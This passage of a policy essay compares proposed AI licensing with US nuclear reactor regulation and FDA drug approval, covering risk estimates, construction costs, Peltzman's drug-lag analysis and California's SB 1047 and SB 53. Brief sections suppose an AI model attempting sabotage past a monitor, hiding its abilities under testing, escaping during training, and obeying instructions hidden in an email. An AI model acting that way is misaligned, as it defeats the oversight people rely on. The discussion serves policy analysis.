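This plant is ten times better than the benchmark, but the first line assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that whatever cut the outside power, such as a flood, ruins both generators. Cooling then fails 0.52% of the time, and the core suffers damage about once in 3,800 years, which is much worse than the benchmark. Something similar happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and its tsunami flooded the backup generators.

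The NRC's advisers knew about such problems and warned in 1987 that any analysis would be incomplete, and that the methods of the time mostly described a plant's design, not how well people ran it. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and used them instead to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough. Staff also spent several years trying to define a "large release" of radiation for a further goal, and gave up in 1993.

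### The safety record

The worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It began with small equipment failures and melted about half of the reactor's core, but there was no major release of dangerous radiation. The NRC then paid much more attention to operators' training, emergency planning and how small faults can lead to large accidents.

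US plants have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the NRC opened, and this is the only core melt on that scale. If every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, the chance of at least one such accident would have been about 36%. The record is consistent with the benchmark but also with a risk several times higher or lower, so half a century of operation is too short to test the benchmark directly.

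Minor incidents at nuclear plants are common enough to study statistically. *Uranium Triangle*, a 2022 study of reactor licensing, found that when an operating licence took 1% longer to obtain, the plant later reported 0.4% fewer low-level safety incidents a month. This doesn't prove that the longer review prevented the incidents, but if reviews took longer only because some plants were worse, those plants should have had more incidents. It is less certain that fewer minor incidents also mean fewer meltdowns.

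### What it cost to build

Excluding interest, US reactors cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s, while those completed after Three Mile Island cost up to nearly $11,000, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). Some other countries avoided such an increase.

| Country | Earlier reactors, per kilowatt | Later reactors, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (after 1979) |
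| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (1972) | $1,762–2,061 (2008 to 2013) |
| China | about $5,180 (1987) | about $1,300 (most recent) |

The Asian figures deserve some caution because independent bodies have verified little of the cost data from these three countries (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020, *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*).

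The clearest evidence against regulation comes from plants that were under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Pielke reports that plants completed after the accident typically cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. The NRC applied new requirements to them during construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. But regulation was already growing before the accident, and even before the NRC existed. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

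Dividing the blame more precisely is difficult. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied 107 US plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even when builders repeated a standard design. From 1976 to 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules, poor planning and low morale all contributed. The researchers also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of that increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, and about another 30% to design changes, some made for safety. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons, such as waiting for tools and materials.

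*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares a typical US plant of 1987 with a well-run one. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer. The model attributes 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the delay to the regulator, and 41% of the extra cost to the design and management teams. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions, one of which is that the regulator was responsible for all the rework that followed from incomplete designs. That assumption may overstate the NRC's share. But the comparison also omits any cost that regulation imposed on both plants, which could be large.

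The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for the rise in costs and argues that neither a lack of standard designs nor private ownership can explain it. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) suggests that the power of local governments partly explains why construction is slower in Western countries than in East Asia.

No new US reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016. Companies have started only two new reactor projects since the 1990s. They abandoned one, in South Carolina, in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other, two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, up from an initial estimate of $14 billion. The Department of Energy traced Vogtle's overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and inexperienced workers. The NRC did not directly cause any of these problems, although the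 workers were inexperienced because the country had stopped building reactors.

Licensing is slow, and the delay costs much more than the fees. In the second part of his series, Pielke puts the fees for a combined licence at $50–100 million and the average review at six years. Each extra year before construction adds about $700 million in financing costs to a $10 billion project.

Scholl is therefore right that the NRC made nuclear power more expensive, but "blocked" is too strong. The agency licensed Vogtle, and cheap natural gas would have made new reactors hard to sell in any case. The worst damage seems to have come from changing the rules while companies were building reactors. An AI authority could avoid some of this by applying new rules only to models not yet in training. But it would need an exception for newly discovered dangers, which would probably be frequent because the field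 changes so quickly.

### Deaths from the coal burned instead

A country that builds fewer reactors has to get more of its electricity from other sources. In 1980 the NRC's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. They proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause no more than 10 deaths from cancer, and ideally fewer than two.

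Suppose a reactor only just meets the benchmark, so that its core suffers damage once in 10,000 years and its containment fails in a tenth of those accidents. Suppose each release of radiation kills 10,000 people, a deliberately pessimistic figure. The expected toll is then 0.1 deaths a year, or six over a working life of 60 years. If a regulator delayed this reactor by one year to make it perfectly safe, and a coal plant ran in its place, the delay would cause between 10 and 200 deaths and prevent an expected six.

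The coal figure is old. Modern coal plants are cleaner, and gas would have replaced some of the missing reactors, so the real loss would often be smaller. A long review also doesn't have to delay a plant if the company applies early. But the comparison shows how a regulator can reduce the risk it is responsible for while increasing the total risk. The NRC's 1986 policy was that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than competing ways of generating electricity. This limits nuclear risk but doesn't count the deaths a reactor prevents by replacing coal. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, argue that licensing should weigh the results of risk assessment against other costs and benefits, which could include those deaths.

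The same trade-off arises with AI that might cure diseases, as in Bostrom's calculations. But a regulator can estimate both sides of the trade-off for a reactor, whereas nobody knows how likely an AI system is to cause extinction.

### Reform since 2024

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which gave the NRC new tools for strengthening its workforce and required it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order that set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging nuclear power. This is a step back towards the AEC, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it.

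So far the order's most visible results are new rules. In October 2026 the NRC finished its first major change to reactor regulation under the order. The rule lets companies support their applications with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has tested, though the NRC will still evaluate each commercial project itself (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Newsroom America also reported another October rule, meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent advisers to new designs and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A larger overhaul, which runs to 553 pages according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*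 (2026), was still a proposal in July.

Critics say the NRC is losing its independence. E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* cited people with knowledge of a meeting at which administration officials suggested that NRC approval should be a foregone conclusion once the Energy Department or the Pentagon had assessed a reactor. The senior Democrat on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) complained in opening remarks that the White House could now quietly influence the NRC's rules and that commissioners' votes on them were no longer public. *'Not under attack'* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Congress the agency was not under attack.

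Staffing may matter more than any single rule. Shorter deadlines and fewer experts leave less time to examine each reactor. A Democratic congresswoman quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction* said the NRC had lost nearly 500 professional staff since Trump took office. Even the Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), which proposes abolishing mandatory hearings and narrowing the advisers' role, recommends adequate staffing in key offices.

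Nobody will know soon whether these changes have made reactors more dangerous. If each reactor's annual chance of core damage doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every 50 years instead of every 100, and it could take decades to notice. The added risk would be just as hard to notice if a president weakened an AI authority, but the first evidence might be the disaster the authority was meant to prevent. How far a president may control an independent agency therefore matters for Khanna's proposal.

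### A fault tree for a frontier model

The NRC's calculations work because engineers can break a rare disaster into failures common enough to count. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in which it never happens. The world's reactors have run for fewer than 30,000 years in total. But a few hundred starts are enough to check that a generator fails no more than about 1% of the time, and engineers can then use a fault tree to combine such failure rates into an estimate of the disaster's probability.

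A frontier developer could try something similar. Suppose a disaster happens only if a model attempts sabotage, a monitoring system misses the attempt, and staff fail to shut the model down in time. If each step had a 1% probability, the chance of disaster would be one in a million. Developers can test monitors and rehearse shutdowns, so they could estimate some of these probabilities.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how often a model will attempt sabotage in circumstances it has never encountered. Figures for one model also may not apply to its successor, whereas a new generator is usually much like the old one. The tree could be missing a branch, because a more capable model may find a route to disaster that nobody has imagined. The steps also aren't independent. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, one flaw could disable both, just as the flood ruined both generators. Häggström's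 warning about systems that hide their abilities suggests that an AI model, unlike a generator, might behave better because someone is testing it.

This doesn't rule out licensing. The AEC licensed reactors for years before anyone could calculate the chance of a meltdown, relying on pessimistic assumptions and layers of protection. But those assumptions required some idea of the worst that could happen. Engineers knew what was in a reactor core and could put a thick building around it. An AI model has no such containment, since anyone who steals a copy can run it on other suitable computers, including in countries where a US regulator has no power. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual template for addressing that problem.

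Khanna's agency could still borrow much from the NRC, including on-site inspectors, independent advisers and the power to refuse a licence. But it would have no benchmark for deciding when to grant one. Officials would have to rely on their own judgement, and a developer might not know what evidence would satisfy them. That makes Scholl's objection stronger for AI than for reactors, because an agency that can't define "safe enough" could refuse or approve almost anything.

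## The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has no single number for "safe enough" either. It agrees with each drug's maker on what the drug must achieve, and the maker must then show that it does. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for a similar approval system for AI in October 2026. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), he argued that a company must do roughly a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA about a new drug, and that AI should face at least that requirement.

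The Trump administration has wavered on whether to regulate AI models like drugs. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the idea. By July 2026 the administration's outgoing AI adviser was ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

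### How a drug gets approved

The FDA uses approval regulation, meaning nobody may sell a product until its maker has supplied evidence that satisfies the regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating frontier AI this way, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) both describe the process.

1. The company tests a promising compound for toxicity and works out the dose.
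2. It sends the FDA a plan for trials on people. The agency can change or stop a trial at any point.
3. The trials run in phases, usually starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with several thousand patients.
4. The company submits all its results, and FDA experts take 6 to 10 months to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
5. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects and searches health records for others. It can withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous.

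Before the main trials, the company and the FDA agree on an endpoint, the measurable result that will count as success, such as survival after five years. The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, which can be measured sooner and predicts the result doctors care about.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found that the FDA has much more power over drug companies before a drug goes on sale than afterwards. A company still waiting for approval to sell its product has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas large technology companies can treat a fine as a business expense.

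The agency's independence is less impressive. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from drug companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency has to report to those companies on how it spends the money and whether it meets its deadlines. An AI regulator funded the same way would depend on a handful of developers, and losing the fees of even one could hurt it.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

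In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA at most 180 days to object.

The law's great success was keeping thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness, off the American market. Regulators in other countries had approved the drug, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. *Certified Safe* puts the American total at 17 and attributes those cases to the manufacturer having been free to give the drug to doctors as an experiment.

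The scandal helped pass a law that Congress had designed for another purpose. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. His 1962 amendments required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over human trials.

Supporters of an "FDA for AI" usually cite thalidomide, which the FDA stopped under the 1938 law, while opponents usually cite the drawbacks of the 1962 amendments. The best-known benefit and the best-known drawback therefore come from different rules.

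### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active chemical from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how much of this fall the amendments caused and whether patients gained or lost.

He assumed that the number of new drugs in a year, n, depends on a gap:

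n = k(N* − N)

N is the number of drugs already developed, and N* is the number that companies want to have on the market, which rises with prescriptions and spending on doctors. Companies close a fraction k of the gap each year. Data from 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about two-thirds. If the same pattern had continued, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than they did. Peltzman therefore blamed the amendments for the whole fall.

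He then estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Each year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of about $52 million a year before the amendments and $10 million a year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, losing $42 million a year for ever is equivalent to losing $420 million at once, and the country took another loss of this size for each year that fewer new drugs appeared.

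Four years after their introduction, the pre-1962 drugs had kept their share of the market. If some of the earlier surplus had been an illusion created by misleading advertising, their sales should have dropped as doctors discovered which drugs didn't work. Peltzman concluded that the amendments prevented little waste and cost patients $300–400 million a year in lost innovation. Overall, the amendments did as much harm as a 5–10% tax on all the drugs Americans bought.

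Economists have argued about this result ever since. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal, and a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website called the policy community's reception of such studies "exceedingly chilly". One weakness is that the result relies on a predicted recovery that never came. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. If the model had predicted that the number would stay at 27, the estimate of the later fall would have been about 40% rather than 61%.

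The comparison with Britain is more convincing. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Researchers in both countries had access to the same science, so the amendments probably caused much of the decline.

Peltzman's claim that they prevented little waste is weaker. He assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works, but the main reason for running trials is that this is hard to tell. He also checked the American Medical Association's reviews of new drugs. By his count, the reviewers doubted the value of 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. He argued that the money wasted was still about the same share of the drugs' benefits in both periods.

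Peltzman acknowledged that his analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which is its most important limitation for existential risk. He said a separate study of those drugs made the amendments look even worse. In any case, he measured the effect of rules added to an existing safety check. An AI authority would probably want some of those rules, such as control over trials and freedom from deadlines. It would have less use for a test of whether a model works, because the most dangerous models would probably pass it easily.

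### Deaths from waiting

When a drug arrives late, people can die waiting for it, and the delay can also cost money. By the mid-1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag". According to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, developing a drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s but most of a decade by 1976, and cost 10 to 20 times as much. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation had also become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

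Beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure, are the standard example of harm from slow drug approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says the FDA approved the first of them three years after Europe did and took years longer to approve its most important uses. It cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

The essay gives no matching estimate of the lives that approval saves. Such an estimate would be hard to make because it would have to include lives saved when companies abandoned dangerous drugs early, knowing that the FDA would refuse them. Thalidomide and the 1937 poisoning show that approval saves some lives, but not that it saves more people than died waiting.

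Approval can also be quick when a government wants it to be. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is evidence that approval had been slower than necessary and that a regulator can speed up without giving up its power to refuse.

### Blame and caution

McGinnis argues that the public blames licensing officials for bad approvals but hardly notices bad refusals. This also explains why drug regulators are cautious, since few families learn that a delayed drug would have saved a relative.

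Suppose approving a bad drug and delaying a good one would each cause 1,000 deaths. An official who cared only about lives would approve any drug more likely to be good than bad. An official who expected ten times as much blame for deaths from an approved drug as for deaths from a delay would approve a drug only if its chance of being bad was below one in eleven, or about 9%. That official would delay every drug with a 9% to 50% chance of being bad, although approving those drugs would save lives on average.

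This bias is much less harmful when a wrong approval could cause extinction, which is permanent, while a wrong refusal can be reversed the next year. On the earlier figures, delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to at most 62 million deaths, so a regulator that counted only people now alive should order the delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A regulator with the tenfold bias would order it for a reduction of only 0.075 points. Future generations can't complain, but the bias would partly make up for this, because its threshold is close to the 0.1 points that would be right for someone who expects humanity to last another 1,000 years and counts everyone who lives in that time.

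However, an AI authority might not be biased toward caution. Officials are cautious because they fear blame, and nobody would be left to blame them for extinction. They would still worry about smaller accidents, but that would protect against extinction only where the same precautions prevent both. The harm from delay would also be easier to see than it is for most drugs, since a developer with a finished model worth billions would complain loudly. The FDA faced similar pressure in 1988, when more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside its headquarters to demand experimental treatments. Such pressure is rare in drug regulation, but an AI authority would face it with almost every application.

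### What carries over to AI

*Certified Safe* gives several reasons to think approval would suit frontier AI. Developers build models in roughly the same stages, so a regulator could insert checks between them. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so the regulator would have few applications to review. Companies also know far more about their models than the government does, and having to prove safety would make them share what they know. Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote a study of the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, made the same point in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

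The AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss whether AI needs its own FDA. The institute took no position on creating a new agency. It found that FDA-style approval would work best for particular applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, because a regulator can test whether the program does its job. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list the harms in advance. For these models, the institute suggested looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole banking system. It still wanted developers to document the models.

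This is a serious problem for a dedicated authority, because frontier models are general-purpose by definition. An authority concerned only with existential risk would have a shorter list of harms to check, such as help with biological weapons or resistance to shutdown. But *Certified Safe* warns that even this list might be incomplete, because the risks are new. It cites a discussion of this difficulty in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell.

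### Where the comparison fails

The pill on sale is the same chemical as the pill in the trial, but developers keep updating an AI model after release, and customers connect it to new tools or train it further. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many models are released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. A review as long as the FDA's could take up most of a model's useful life. Reviewing every update would overwhelm the regulator, but if it reviewed only the original model, it would be approving something that people no longer used.

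AI also has no agreed endpoint. Altman suggested testing whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, which would be a surrogate endpoint for loss of control. Doctors can check whether a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage is useful by seeing whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. Nobody can check in this way whether models that are unable to copy themselves are less likely to cause human extinction.

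Advanced AI also has no equivalent of a drug's trial population. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one death, so the FDA will probably approve the drug. If a million people then took it, about 100 would die, but doctors would probably notice the pattern before then, and the FDA could withdraw the drug. Drug approval therefore relies on learning from deaths after release. An AI regulator could not learn from existential catastrophes in this way, because the first one would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

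The most awkward difference between regulating drugs and regulating AI is when the law applies. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can market a drug, and an untested compound in a laboratory is dangerous only to the people near it. But an AI model could escape during training, or a thief could copy it. The developer could also use it internally for months, including to build its successor, without selling anything. Some proposals would make developers evaluate a model before using it internally. Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them.

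Foreign products raise a similar problem. The FDA can have border officials hold a suspect drug, and Americans who never take it are safe. But a foreign AI model could harm Americans even if nobody in the United States used it.

### Approval in stages

One reply is to require approval before training as well as before release. The FDA does something similar, since it can stop a human trial long before a drug goes on sale. *Certified Safe* develops a version for AI, based mainly on how the government certifies new aircraft. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold.

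- Before training, the developer would forecast what the model will be able to do and show that thieves could not steal it. The regulator would then decide whether to authorise the training.
- During training, officials would monitor progress, set the requirements for release and agree with the developer on an experiment to test each one.
- After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
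- If the model passed, the licence would state how the developer could use it, and the regulator could recall it later.

Training can produce abilities that nobody predicted, so the first stage would rest partly on guesswork. Tests on the half-trained model would show whether its abilities exceeded the forecast, and officials could halt training if they did. This would address dangers that appear gradually, but not a model that hid its abilities.

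*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a developer could falsify results or secretly use a model inside the company. The threshold could also become outdated. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If that trend continued, the regulator would have to lower the threshold and review many more companies, or keep it and miss some dangerous models.

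*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing such controls gradually. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a large training run. Later, they might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might need permission, as companies already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and would require a safety case for a model's release before its development begins. It argues that approval regulation would be constitutional, whereas opponents say that licensing a system that produces speech would violate the First Amendment. The AI Now Institute adds that Congress would have to spell out the agency's powers, because in 2024 courts stopped deferring to agencies'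 readings of ambiguous laws.

A safety case deals with the lack of an agreed endpoint by letting the developer propose its own evidence. The regulator then has to find the flaws in an argument written by people who know more than it does and badly want approval.

Even a mediocre reviewer could help. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and the regulator refuses 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. About 1.2% of the models it approves will be dangerous. But most of this benefit disappears if developers can keep trying. A dangerous model with an independent 20% chance of passing each review has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten. To prevent this, the regulator would need to set the tests in advance and treat each failure as evidence against the next application.

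The best argument for requiring approval may be that it produces evidence. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, cited by the AI Now Institute, observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers already test their own models, but they choose the tests and can release a model whatever the results. An approval rule would remove that freedom, but whether it led to better safety research or only to more paperwork would depend on whether the regulator was willing to reject applications. If companies expected eventual approval regardless of what they submitted, they would spend the money on improving their applications instead of on safety research.

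## The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 and their critics

Licensing AI became a serious political proposal on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman said he would form a new agency that could grant a licence and "take that license away" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*).

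The senators had other worries. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said his biggest nightmare was perhaps huge job losses, and Dick Durbin talked about the abuse of children on social media. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed regulating the technology itself and asked for rules on particular uses.

In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for a law, which Congress never enacted. Under the framework, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would monitor AI's effects on employment, and its staff would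 face strict conflict-of-interest rules. Other parts of the framework dealt with deepfakes, children and exports to China.

The framework didn't mention extinction, so its oversight body might have spent most of its time on other harms. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham was less suited to reducing existential risk, because it would have licensed only platforms with very large numbers of users and sales. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. A similarly obscure company could build a dangerous model without a licence.

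### Three problems with frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a fuller argument for government control. Its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that three problems set frontier models apart from other software.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Users also discover abilities after release. They found, for example, that some models solve more problems when told to reason step by step.
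- **Unsafe deployment.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may obey them.
- **Proliferation.** Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on public websites.

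Each problem makes the others worse. A developer may release a model without knowing that it is dangerous, and criminals or hostile governments may have copies by the time anyone finds out. Rules for hospitals or banks would do little to prevent this, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to begin during development.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed three building blocks. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. Developers would have to give regulators information, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. A public authority would enforce the standards through fines or possibly licences.

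A licence to deploy would work much like drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to develop, because a model can do harm before its release. A developer would need adequate security and a risk assessment before it started training. Similar rules already apply to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they can fly, and to American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs, which must register and accept inspections.

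The paper was more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. It called licensing excessive for the models of 2023 and took no position on whether a new or existing agency should administer it. It also warned that hasty rules could become outdated, burden safety research, strengthen the leading companies and lead to regulatory capture. Much of the later debate was over how serious these dangers were.

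### California's two attempts

Outside Washington, the most important proposal was SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned and President Biden had used in an executive order. Legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

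SB 1047 would originally have required developers to certify their own precautions to a new Frontier Model Division in California's technology department, and a false certificate would have been perjury. No version of the bill required a licence. In August 2024, after pressure from AI companies, legislators dropped the division and the threat of perjury. They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved guidance and changes to the list of models covered.

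Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had written the 2024 article with Guha. The group recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

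| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | none |
| Main duty of large developers | certify precautions under penalty of perjury | follow a safety plan and hire an outside auditor | publish a safety plan and follow it |
| State approval before release | no | no | no |
| Outcome | amended | vetoed | in force since January 2026 |

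SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, even though Newsom had objected to regulating models by size. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send summaries to the office describing the risks from using their models internally.

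This partly meets the first of the five conditions, because officials can now learn something about models that the public hasn't seen. But nobody in California can use the law to hold back a dangerous model until its developer proves it safe. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's later law did create an office for frontier AI. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* says its author would prefer an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but treats light rules like these as easier to pass in the meantime.

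### Enforcement when training gets cheaper

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a licence would stop only people who obey the law. To catch the others, a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. That would become harder every year, because better chips and algorithms keep making a model with given abilities less expensive to train. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the best free language models in 2023, took only 384 chips and two months to train, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million.

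If training costs fell as fast as they did for image recognition, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $10 million after about eight and a half years. If costs fell by two-thirds every year, it would take just over four years. Governments would eventually have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would buy "a few years of time" at most.

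Events have supported the part of this prediction about costs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that was about as good at mathematics and programming as one OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. Developers have also learned to improve a model by letting it work for longer on each question, which isn't covered by a threshold based on training. But the most capable models have become more expensive, and only a few companies can afford to train them. A regulator could therefore still track the companies likely to reach a new danger first.

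A delay of a few years could also be very valuable. In some of Bostrom's examples, the best delay was no longer than that. Licensing would be worth having if developers used the time to make AI safer, or if governments used it to prepare for when anyone could build such a model, but it would be much less useful otherwise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could enforce it, since an unenforceable rule wouldn't keep competitors out. Both could be true if honest small companies obeyed the law while criminals and foreign governments ignored it. Even then, the law would reduce the number of people building dangerous models, each of whom might independently cause a disaster.

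Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that licensing is especially inadequate if it covers only models above a certain scale. That is a good reason to have other rules too, but the largest models are a sensible place to start for existential risk because new abilities usually appear in them first.

### What regulators would have to know

Guha and colleagues examined four kinds of AI regulation and found that each requires knowledge or skills that governments often lack.

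Disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect. Registration needs a definition of which models are dangerous, and size is a poor guide. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, adds that a developer could train several models just below a size threshold and combine their outputs. Audits need agreed standards, which are hard to set even for bias in hiring, though it is much easier to measure than the risk of extinction. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then twice delayed enforcing it because companies didn't know what to measure.

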